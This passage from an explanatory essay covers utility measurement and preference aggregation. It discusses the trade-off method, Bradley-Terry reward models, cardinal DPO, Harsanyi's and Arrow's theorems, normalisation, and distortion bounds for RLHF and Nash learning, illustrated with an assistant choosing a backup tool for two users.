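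Lipman and colleagues measured the decision weights and λ for each student separately. Correcting for these lowered the average utility of the mildest of three health conditions from 0.75 to 0.506. They also valued the conditions by time trade-off, in which students judged how many healthy years are as good as 20 years with the condition. The correction lowered that method's average for the mildest condition from 0.665 to 0.492, which brought the results of the two methods closer together.

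Agreement between methods does not show that the figure is right. The official Dutch value for the same condition is 0.876, and the correction moved both methods' estimates further from it. The students were young and healthy, which may explain part of the difference. Twenty-nine of them also valued a condition below another that was at least as bad in every respect.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, recommended corrections of this kind for cases in which nobody can work through the biases with the person. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes how they fit a model with loss aversion and distorted probabilities to a person's choices, then keep only its utilities for giving advice. This treats both loss aversion and distorted probabilities as errors. A person who misjudges a 2 per cent risk would probably accept the correction, but the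 thesis writer might, on reflection, stand by caring more about losses than about gains. An assistant that ran the hybrid tool for her would then be taking a risk that her answers, at face value, had ruled out. If the assistant can talk to her, it does better to point out the conflict and ask.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) avoids the need for a correction by asking questions in which the distortions cancel out. In one of its experiments, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and considered two operations. With the first disease, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one 2. With the second, the common operation would give them 6 years, and they filled in the number of years from the new one that would make the two operations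 equally good to them. The average answer was 11.3. The researchers then replaced the 6 with each person's own answer and asked again, and repeated this twice more.

Let s be the weight a person gives to having the second disease and t the weight she gives to having the first. If x₁ is her first answer and x₂ her second, then

s·[u(x₁) − u(6)] = t·[u(5) − u(2)] and s·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = t·[u(5) − u(2)].

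The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from 6 years to x₁ is worth as much as the step from x₁ to x₂. Ramsey derived equal steps in the same way, but he needed a proposition the person considered as likely as not. Here s and t can have any positive values, as long as they stay the same from one question to the next. They stay the same under the modern version of prospect theory if the second disease always leaves the person with more years than the first.

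The method therefore works even when nobody knows the probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe told people only that about 66 per cent of older patients with their symptoms had the first disease, and that the figure would be lower for a young person. An assistant could likewise ask about outcomes "if the connection drops" without knowing how often it drops.

Twenty of the same people also answered standard gambles between 6 years and the longest life they had named. The table compares the average results, which for the trade-off questions come from 41 people.

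| Years of life | Utility by trade-off method | Utility by standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.698 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 31.5 | 1 | 1 |

People who followed expected utility would have given the same numbers in both columns. In a parallel experiment with money, the standard-gamble figures were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, much closer to the trade-off values. Someone who saw only the gamble answers would conclude that extra years of life lose value much faster than extra money. The trade-off answers showed similar curves for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution about life to departures from expected utility.

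Overweighting small probabilities cannot explain the whole gap. Someone who overweights them should give up 11.3 certain years of life for a less than 25 per cent chance of living 31.5 years, yet on average people demanded a chance of more than 50 per cent. Wakker and Deneffe suspect that people who have to answer with a probability focus too much on the probabilities and so dislike the risk more. Loss aversion would also lead people to demand a higher probability.

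In the trade-off method, each question uses the answer to the one before, so errors build up, and the ninth value may be three times as uncertain as the first. Some people also took a shortcut and added the same number of years or the same sum of money each time. The method also needs outcomes that come in amounts. If a backup can only finish today, finish tomorrow or fail, there is no amount for the person to fill in, so an assistant would have to ask about a quantity, such as the number of days of writing lost.

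### What choice frequencies measure

Developers of language models usually show someone two responses to the same prompt and record which one she prefers, rather than asking her about gambles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The scores are cardinal because training averages them, although each person has only said which of two responses is better.

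The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the model gives the probability that a person picks y₂ over y₁ as

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Rearranging this gives

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(y₂) − r(y₁).

The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks y₂. It is about 1 if she picks y₂ 73 per cent of the time, about 2 at 88 per cent, and about 4.6 at 99 per cent. The model treats an inconsistent choice as a random error of judgment and uses the size of the typical error as the unit of reward. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to the answers of language models, does the same.

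However, how often someone makes a mistake depends on how easily she can see which response is better, and an obvious improvement may be trivial. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections, one that fixes a glaring spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People will choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both corrections about the same difference in reward.

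The backup example has the same problem. Suppose the thesis writer picks A over B 99 times out of 100, since she has no reason to want a later backup, and also picks B over C 99 times out of 100. The model then puts both steps at 4.6, so her utility for B is halfway between C and A, at 0.5, the same as the photographer's. An assistant that relied on this figure would run the fast tool and take a one-in-ten risk of losing her thesis.

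Real datasets make matters worse, because they usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses and so record no frequency at all. Developers fit the rewards by minimising −ln P for the choice that each person made. For one comparison on its own, this quantity keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so the comparison sets no limit on the difference. The limit has to come from comparisons of similar responses, from the restricted flexibility of the reward model, or from a penalty that the developer adds. (When the comparisons come from different people, the frequencies also mix one person's wavering with disagreement between people.)

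Choice frequencies carry information about strength of preference when people waver because two responses matter almost equally to them. But they don't show how strong a preference is when the better response is obvious, as it often is when the other contains a serious error.

### One model for many prompts

Training changes a whole language model at once, so improving it on one prompt can make it worse on another. An order of responses may therefore not be enough, because the model may be unable to give the best response to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts through a training run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model improved overall, but by the training measure it ended up worse than it had started on 27 per cent of the prompts.

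A developer therefore has to choose between whole models, which is like choosing between gambles. The developer doesn't know which prompt a user will type next, just as someone deciding which tool to run doesn't know whether the disk will fail. One model may give a slightly clumsy answer to a question about films and a correct answer about drug doses, while another does the reverse. The developer has to weigh a gain in one case against a loss in the other.

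Whitfill and Slocum make the comparison exact. If the developer's preferences between models satisfy the vNM axioms, then some reward r exists such that she prefers the model with the higher value of

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x)·r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. She can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number without changing her preferences, and she can add a separate constant for each prompt. She can't double the rewards for the question about drug doses alone, because that would make her favour models that answer it well. The prompts need a common unit, and comparing two responses to the same prompt does not supply one.

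Their impossibility theorem has a short proof. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but the first cares more about the prompt that favours the first model, and the second cares more about the other prompt. They would label every pair of responses identically, so any algorithm that uses only those labels must pick the same model for both, and one of them will get the model she considers worse. The thesis writer and the photographer are in the same position.

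The theorem covers any training method, but only one type of data. It assumes that each label records which of two responses to a single prompt is better, but not how often the person would repeat the choice. A developer who added the Bradley–Terry assumption would get a common unit, though possibly a wrong one. She could also ask people to compare whole models, or gambles across prompts. As in the vNM theorem, they would not have to give any numbers. Whitfill and Slocum's proof supports the claim that alignment needs feedback that spans more than one prompt, which is weaker than their subtitle, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*. They suggest lottery choices as a subject for future work.

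### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum collected feedback as willingness to pay, asking people for the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money is then the common unit across prompts. The thesis writer might pay $2 to have her backup a day sooner and $38 to avoid losing her files. B then lies 38/40 of the way from C to A, which again gives 0.95.

Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs of responses from two public datasets. In one, a labeller valued getting a list of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error code at 6.34. In another, the value of getting a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was only 0.13. The labellers reported that adding a price made each comparison take 6 to 10 per cent longer. They agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small set that several of them labelled.

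Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO to use the prices. Their version, cardinal DPO, adjusts the model so that the difference between its implied scores for two responses is as close as possible to the stated price. They compared it with DPO in three experiments.

In the first, a labeller saw two models that differed on only three prompts, so she could judge the models as wholes. She also ranked and priced the responses to each prompt. Cardinal DPO favoured the model she preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, cardinal DPO was right 91.7 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3 per cent. (The two figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.)

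This experiment provides the study's most direct evidence, because it checks each method against a person's own overall judgment. Ordinary DPO picked the right model in five cases out of six using only an ordinal record. But the experiment is small. With three prompts, a labeller could add up the prices she had just given and choose accordingly, which nobody could do for the thousands of prompts that a real model answers.

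The second experiment replaced people with a reward model. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO was told only which score was higher. Cardinal DPO reached a mean reward 50 per cent higher than ordinary DPO. This suggests roughly how much perfect information about strength of preference would help, but the prices people give are much noisier than the model's scores.

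The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the human prices. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response in 51.6 per cent of cases and ordinary DPO in 51.1 per cent, both close to chance. When the researchers weighted each case by its stated price, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Ordinary DPO did better where the difference was a matter of style, at 66.7 per cent against 55.6. These results fit the idea that prices direct training towards the cases people care about.

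On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, cardinal DPO won 5.9 per cent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 3.8 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55 per cent more wins, but both models lost more than nine times in ten, and they give no margin of error for the gap of 2.1 percentage points. The size of the advantage also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At one value, the price-weighted figures were 75.6 per cent for cardinal DPO and 47.2 per cent for ordinary DPO, and at another they were 28.2 and 22.8 per cent. Cardinal DPO scored higher each time, but these results are weak evidence of how much a large, well-trained model would gain.

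The payments in the study were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics suggesting that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, it does no harm, because only the unit changes. But the scale will be wrong if they exaggerate more for some improvements than for others, for example by naming a high price for medical accuracy because that seems the responsible answer.

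The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $100 is worth twenty times as much as $5. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for large ones. Suppose a person has $1,000 and her utility for money is logarithmic, as Bernoulli proposed. If she would pay $5 to fix a typo and $500 to fix a medical error, the method records the second correction as 100 times as important. But giving up $500 lowers her utility about 138 times as much as giving up $5. Her prices therefore understate the importance of the most serious errors, and they can never exceed the money she has.

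The prices a person puts on guaranteed improvements may also reflect strength of feeling, which can differ from vNM utility if the person dislikes risk itself. These prices yield vNM utilities only if the person is neutral towards risks involving small sums of money, which the experiments did not test.

Graded labels ask less of people than prices do. Some datasets record whether one response is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. Developers have used such labels by picking numbers for them. For Llama 2, a language model from 2023, Meta's researchers tried requiring a reward margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing justifies these particular numbers, and estimate the boundaries between labels from the data. In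 one version of their method, the chance that a person picks a given label is

σ(upper boundary − d) − σ(lower boundary − d),

where d is the difference in reward between the two responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together until the labels that people chose become as probable as possible. On comparisons kept out of training, Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the label to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

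These labels can separate the typo from the medical error if people call the first correction slight and the second significant. But the top label has no upper boundary, so replacing a spreadsheet error code with a proper answer and removing advice that could kill someone may both count as "significantly better". Whitfill and Slocum's proof then applies again, since two developers could give every pair the same graded label and still disagree about which of those two corrections matters more. The estimated boundaries between labels are also measured in units set by the random error in people's judgments, as Bradley–Terry rewards are, so a wide gap between two labels may only mean that people rarely confuse them.

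## Weighing several people's preferences against each other

Suppose the thesis writer, Ann, and the photographer, Ben, share a computer, so the assistant has to run one tool for both. Ann's utilities for a backup today, a backup tomorrow and the loss of the files are still 1, 0.95 and 0, and Ben's are 1, 0.5 and 0. The assistant has an accurate scale for each person, and both people rank the outcomes in the same order, but Ann wants the slow tool and Ben wants the fast one.

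The assistant could add up the utilities. The fast tool scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the slow tool 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, so the assistant would choose the fast tool. This sum treats the difference between losing the files and having a backup today as equally important to both people, because each scale sets that difference at 1. But both scales run from 0 to 1 for convenience, and nobody measured how much the difference matters to each person.

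If the files matter more to Ann, her utilities should count for more. If Ben's weight is 1 and Ann's is w, the slow tool scores 0.95w + 0.5 and the fast tool scores 0.9w + 0.9, so the slow tool scores higher when w is above 8. If the hybrid tool is also available, it beats both when w is between about 6.4 and 10. Since Ann has the only draft of a thesis and Ben has copies of his photographs, a weight above 8 may well be right, but we can't tell from the gambles each of them would accept.

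### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for adding weighted utilities instead of combining them in some other way, such as multiplying them. His theorem concerns a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group, as the assistant has to do here. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions. Each person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and so do the planner's. The third condition, named after Pareto, is that if everyone considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M, the planner does too, and if someone also prefers L, the planner prefers L. The planner must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

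W(L) = w₁·EU₁(L) + w₂·EU₂(L) + … + wₙ·EUₙ(L),

with a positive weight for each person.

The proof has two main steps. First, if two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the planner must be indifferent too. The planner's evaluation therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Second, a coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of that person's two expected utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and it gives the planner the same weighted average of the planner's two expected utilities. A function that turns averages into averages in this way, for every pair of lotteries and every bias of the coin, must be a weighted sum plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired in various ways.

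In Ann and Ben's case, let the planner's utility be 1 for a backup today, 0 for losing the files and k for a backup tomorrow. If the fast tool failed 4 per cent of the time, both Ann and Ben would prefer it to the slow tool, so the planner must too. If it failed 60 per cent of the time, both would prefer the slow tool, and so must the planner. Repeating this for every failure rate shows that k must lie between 0.5 and 0.95. Any value in that range satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. Equal weights give k = 0.725, and weighting Ann eight times as heavily as Ben gives k = 0.9.

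Asking more questions about gambles would not narrow the range. If the assistant multiplied all of Ann's utilities by 20, they would still predict each of her choices, and dividing her weight by 20 would leave the planner's ranking unchanged. A weight therefore means nothing until someone chooses a unit for the person's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about equal weights, which the theorem cannot guarantee unless the size of each person's utilities already has a meaning. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, under which the planner is indifferent to people swapping utility levels. This condition makes the weights equal, but only after someone has decided that 0.5 on Ann's scale is the same level as 0.5 on Ben's.

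Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of the group. The observer would have to compare being Ann without her thesis to being Ben without his photographs, and could put both on one scale. But the scale would reflect that observer's preferences, and another observer might compare the two differently. Nebel, a philosopher, describes a view of John Broome's that bases the comparison on this kind of judgment. On this view, when we decide whether a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we also decide how the two benefits compare in size.

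Designers who rely on Harsanyi's theorem still have to supply the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi to justify using a weighted sum of people's utilities to train AI systems, and takes the weights as given.

### Objections to the conditions

The economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether the planner should obey the vNM axioms. Suppose the assistant can save only Ann's files or only Ben's, and the planner considers the two outcomes equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than saving Ann's. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of the axioms can reply, as with the worry about a failing backup, that the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome.

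The Pareto condition is also harder to justify when people disagree about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. They agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. An assistant can avoid this problem by combining people's utilities for outcomes with its own best estimate of the probabilities, instead of asking them to vote on the tools.

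Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection to Harsanyi's use of his theorem to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. They argued that the theorem adds up vNM utilities, which may differ from well-being if people dislike risk itself. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" did not refer to any one cardinal scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi had no settled quantity to confuse with vNM utility. She considers the dispute largely one about words. If she is right, the critics have not found a false step in the argument, but an assistant still has to decide whether Ann's caution should count in the sum in the same way as the harm she would suffer.

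### Rankings, and scales without a common unit

Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice in 1951, wanted to do without such comparisons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He studied rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group, and asked for five conditions:

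- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's preferences always prevail.

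Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition. Suppose Ann, Ben and a colleague must choose among storage companies X, Y and Z. Ann ranks them X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and the colleague ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the group has no best option.

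The backup tools cannot produce such a cycle. Anyone who satisfies the vNM axioms and ranks the outcomes as Ann and Ben do never ranks the hybrid tool last, because that would require their utility for a backup tomorrow to be both above 0.909 and below 0.889. The tools can therefore be ordered from slow to fast so that each person likes a tool less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when preferences have this shape. Restricting preferences in this way avoids the conclusion of Arrow's theorem by giving up universal domain. Majority voting still ignores strength of preference, so the fast tool wins if two people slightly prefer it, even when Ann stands to lose her thesis.

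Sen proved in 1970 that the problem remains even if each person has a cardinal scale, as long as nothing connects one person's scale to another's. The zero and unit of Ann's scale are arbitrary, so her utilities for two options can be any two numbers in the right order. A gap of 0.05 and a gap of 500 describe the same preference. To learn more than the order, the assistant would have to compare that gap with another of Ann's gaps. This requires a third option, which the independence condition forbids it to use. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's proof applies again.

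This does not contradict Harsanyi, who considered a single set of people with fixed preferences. A planner can give those people weights that suit the utility scales in use. Arrow and Sen asked for one rule that would work for every group, without any information about how one person's scale compares with another's.

### Choosing a common unit

Normalisation uses a fixed formula to put people's utilities in a common unit. Equal-range normalisation sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0, as the assistant did when it first added up the utilities. Equal-variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If the three outcomes count equally, the standard deviation is 0.460 for Ann and 0.408 for Ben, so Ann's weight is 0.89 times Ben's.

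Both formulas need a set over which to measure the spread. The assistant could use the three outcomes, or the three tools, since it has to choose between the tools. Ann's values for the tools differ by at most 0.05 and Ben's by at most 0.4, so equalizing their ranges over the tools gives Ann eight times Ben's weight.

| Normalisation | Ann's weight relative to Ben's | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range over outcomes | 1 | Fast |
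| Equal variance over outcomes | 0.89 | Fast |
| Equal range over tools | 8 | Hybrid |
| Equal variance over tools | 8.0 | Hybrid |

For these two people, the choice of set matters far more than the choice of formula. The set can also include outcomes that cannot occur, and these affect the weights. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome, in which a stranger publishes the files, although none of the tools can publish anything. Ann considers this no worse than losing them, but for Ben the step from publication to loss is 19 times as large as the step from loss to a backup today. Everything that the tools can affect now takes up one twentieth of Ben's range. Equal range gives Ann 20 times his weight, and equal variance gives her about 17 times. The slow tool wins under both formulas.

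Equal range assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes. Equal variance assumes that people have the same amount at stake on average, so its weights also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. If "tomorrow" is split into "tomorrow morning" and "tomorrow afternoon", which both people value equally, Ann's weight over outcomes falls from 0.89 to 0.84. Neither assumption fits a case where one person may lose a thesis and the other has spare copies.

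*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a unique set of weights from people's preferences between lotteries alone. This can be a reasonable way to treat people equally when nothing else is known about them. But adopting it is a judgment about fairness, and it can't be used to find out that the thesis matters more. An assistant that knows about the thesis should use that knowledge. It could also leave the weights open and act only when a range of reasonable weights supports the same choice.

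Weights on one person's several aims need a common unit for the same reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's theorem applies to a single decision maker with several criteria. Suppose Ann tells the assistant to give speed and privacy equal weight, and a new tool would finish five hours sooner but lose one point on a privacy score. The tool wins if speed is measured in hours, because the gain is 5, but loses if speed is measured in days, because the gain is only about 0.2. The assistant can't follow Ann's instruction until she says how many hours one point of privacy is worth. She can work this out by choosing between options or gambles that involve both aims. Ann and Ben can't compare their preferences with each other's this way, because neither of them faces a choice between being Ann and being Ben.

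An assistant that adds up reported strengths of preference also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person prefers, removes this incentive. But everyone involved can prefer another available option to the lottery. An even chance of Ann's favourite tool or Ben's has an expected utility of 0.925 for Ann and 0.7 for Ben, while the hybrid tool gives them 0.9275 and 0.725.

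### Points for rank

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, turns rankings into numbers. With three options, each person gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, and the option with the most points wins. Ann ranks the tools slow, hybrid, fast, and Ben ranks them fast, hybrid, slow, so all three tie with 2 points.

Both people would rank a near-copy of the fast tool, with an uglier progress bar, just below the original. If it is added, there are four options and the points run from 3 to 0. The fast tool then wins with 4 points, 1 from Ann and 3 from Ben, while the slow and hybrid tools total 3 each. If the near-copy is of the slow tool instead, the slow tool wins by 4 to 3. Borda points treat each place in the ranking as an equal step in value, so an extra option between two others widens the gap between them. The winner can therefore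 change even though neither person's opinion of the three original tools has changed, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when language model developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to many people's comparisons of responses, the model ranks the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to another response drawn at random from the candidates. Fitting adjusts each response's reward until its predicted win rate against a random candidate matches the observed one, and a higher win rate requires a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response separately.

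A language model can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, so near-copies are common, and the rewards depend partly on how many paraphrases of each answer were in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This correction makes the rewards stable, but it requires choosing how to measure closeness between responses.

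Real reward models also have to use the same parameters for every response, which can violate even the Pareto condition. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the responses can score one response below another even when every person prefers the first. This happens because getting that comparison wrong lets the model match others that affect the training loss more.

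### What pooled comparisons lose

Distortion measures how much average utility a group can lose when a method chooses for it without knowing how strongly its members feel. It is the highest average utility any choice could have achieved, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that if a rule uses only rankings and nothing is assumed about utilities, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, and with many voters the best randomized rule picks an option at random, ignoring the rankings.

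Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived limits by assuming that people make errors in a known way. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's reward is β times its utility to that user. β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means fewer errors. At β = 10, a user picks a response whose utility is 0.1 higher about 73 per cent of the time, and one whose utility is 0.5 higher about 99 per cent of the time.

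Even with unlimited comparisons, the pooled results can conceal the best response. Suppose that β is 10 and that 4.8 per cent of users have utility 1 for response a and 0 for all the others. The remaining users have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for each of the others. The few who love a choose it almost every time, while the rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time, and the two effects cancel out. Every response wins half its comparisons, so nothing in the pooled data distinguishes a from the others. Yet its average utility is about 0.048, five times theirs. When each user makes only one comparison, a method can do no better than guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

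(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large, and 5 when β is 10.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It does without rewards and treats training as a game between two models, in which a model scores when people prefer its response. The solution is a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival, including the model with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues draw straight lines above and below the Bradley–Terry curve to show that the win rate of a response x over a response y, minus one half, is at most

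β·(L·ū(x) − ℓ·ū(y)),

where ū is average utility, L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, with σ the Bradley–Terry curve as before. Put the Nash model in place of x and the best model in place of y. The win rate minus one half is at least 0, so the best model's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash model's, and L/ℓ is exactly the limit above. The guarantee covers the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups of them.

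RLHF's distortion depends on how far training is allowed to move the model. If there is no limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is between roughly β and a multiple of β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) later lowered the upper bound to β·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is only twice the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee.

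Developers normally keep the trained model close to a reference model, the model as it was before this stage of training. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, almost all the comparisons involve a response c, but the reference model hardly ever gives c, so the choice in training is in effect between a and b. Suppose β is again 10 and one user in 5,000 has utility 1 for b and 0 for a and c. All the other users have utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b.

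Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the rare users who love b give it slightly more wins against c than a gets. If c is more than about 21,000 times as common in the data as a or b, these wins outweigh the direct comparisons between a and b, which a usually wins. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and trains the model to produce it, although the average utility is 0.0002 for b and about 0.1 for a, some 500 times higher. If the two responses in a pair are also not chosen independently, the distortion can be unbounded.

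Few developers would collect data so unlike their model's own output, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of RLHF that clips rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to β·B, up to logarithmic factors. B limits the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two. On this scale, a 1,000-fold difference in probability is only about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

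| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training may move the model freely | Between about β and about 2 × β/2 | About β/2 |
| Model stays close to the reference, no limit on mismatch | At least exponential in β | About β/2 |
| Model stays close to the reference, no mismatch, clipped rewards | Proportional to β | About β/2 |

The reply makes RLHF look much safer than the exponential result did, provided developers collect comparisons on responses like those their model gives. Pooling preferences can still lose a lot of utility, because at β = 10 a distortion of β/2 allows an average utility one fifth of what was possible. These are worst cases, and ordinary groups of users may lose far less.

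All these bounds assume a common unit, because every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and share one β. Two people who are equally likely to pick the wrong response must therefore have the same amount at stake. Ann and Ben would both pick a saved file over a lost one almost every time, so this assumption hides the difference in how much the file matters to each of them. The bounds also rely on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that people err less when more is at stake, which fails for the obvious typo because people rarely err there even though little is at stake.

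Within the model, a little more information from each person would help a lot. With many comparisons from each user, a developer could recover each user's utilities and choose the response with the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how utilities depend on the features of responses, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is. They also mention the time people take to answer as a sign of how strongly they feel.

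## Deciding under risk with a ranking alone

Utility scales are hard to measure and harder to combine, so a designer might prefer to give the assistant only a ranking. Ann and Ben agree on the order of a backup today (A), a backup tomorrow (B) and the loss of the files (C), so one ranking would work for both. The ranking alone settles some choices between gambles. For the others, the assistant needs a further rule, and any such rule adds an attitude to risk that the ranking does not contain.

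### What a ranking settles

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome in the ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome the chance is higher. Suppose an engineer improves the fast tool so that half of its failures become backups finished tomorrow. The new version gives A with probability 0.9, B with 0.05 and C with 0.05. Its chance of A is the same as before, and its chance of B or better rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so it dominates the old version.

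None of the three original tools dominates another. The fast tool has the higher chance of A (0.9 against 0 for the slow tool), but the slow tool has the higher chance of B or better (1 against 0.9). The hybrid tool falls between them, with a 0.5 chance of A and a 0.95 chance of B or better.

When one lottery dominates another, strength of preference cannot affect the choice. To see why, think of a lottery's expected utility as a climb from the worst outcome. Every lottery is worth at least u(C). It also earns the step from C to B whenever it reaches B or better, and the step from B to A whenever it reaches A:

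EU(L) = u(C) + [u(B) − u(C)]·P(B or better) + [u(A) − u(B)]·P(A).

The expected utility of L minus that of M is the sum of the steps, each multiplied by the difference between L's and M's chances of climbing it. Every scale that fits the ranking makes the steps positive. So if L has at least as good a chance at both steps and a better chance at one or both, it has the higher expected utility whatever the size of the steps. But if M has the better chance at some step, M has the higher expected utility on a scale that makes this step large enough relative to the other. The same reasoning applies to longer rankings, which only add more steps. L therefore dominates M exactly when L has the higher expected utility on every utility scale that fits the ranking.

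For the fast tool against the slow one, the differences are +0.9 at the upper step and −0.1 at the lower. The fast tool wins if the step from B to A is more than a ninth of the step from C to B. For Ben the two steps are equal, and for Ann the upper one is a nineteenth of the lower. (An assistant that knew only that Ann's ratio was below a ninth could still choose correctly for her.)

In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) wrote that everyone seems to accept dominance as part of rational behaviour, even though he thought economists were too attached to expected utility.

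### How often dominance decides

To estimate roughly how many choices dominance can settle, suppose someone draws two lotteries at random over k strictly ranked outcomes, with every division of the probability equally likely. They can draw each lottery by marking k − 1 random points on a line from 0 to 1. The lengths of the k pieces, from left to right, are the probabilities of the outcomes from worst to best, so the leftmost point marks the chance of the worst outcome, the next point marks the chance of one of the two worst, and so on. One lottery dominates the other if each of its points lies to the left of the other's corresponding point, because it then has the lower chance of a bad result at every level.

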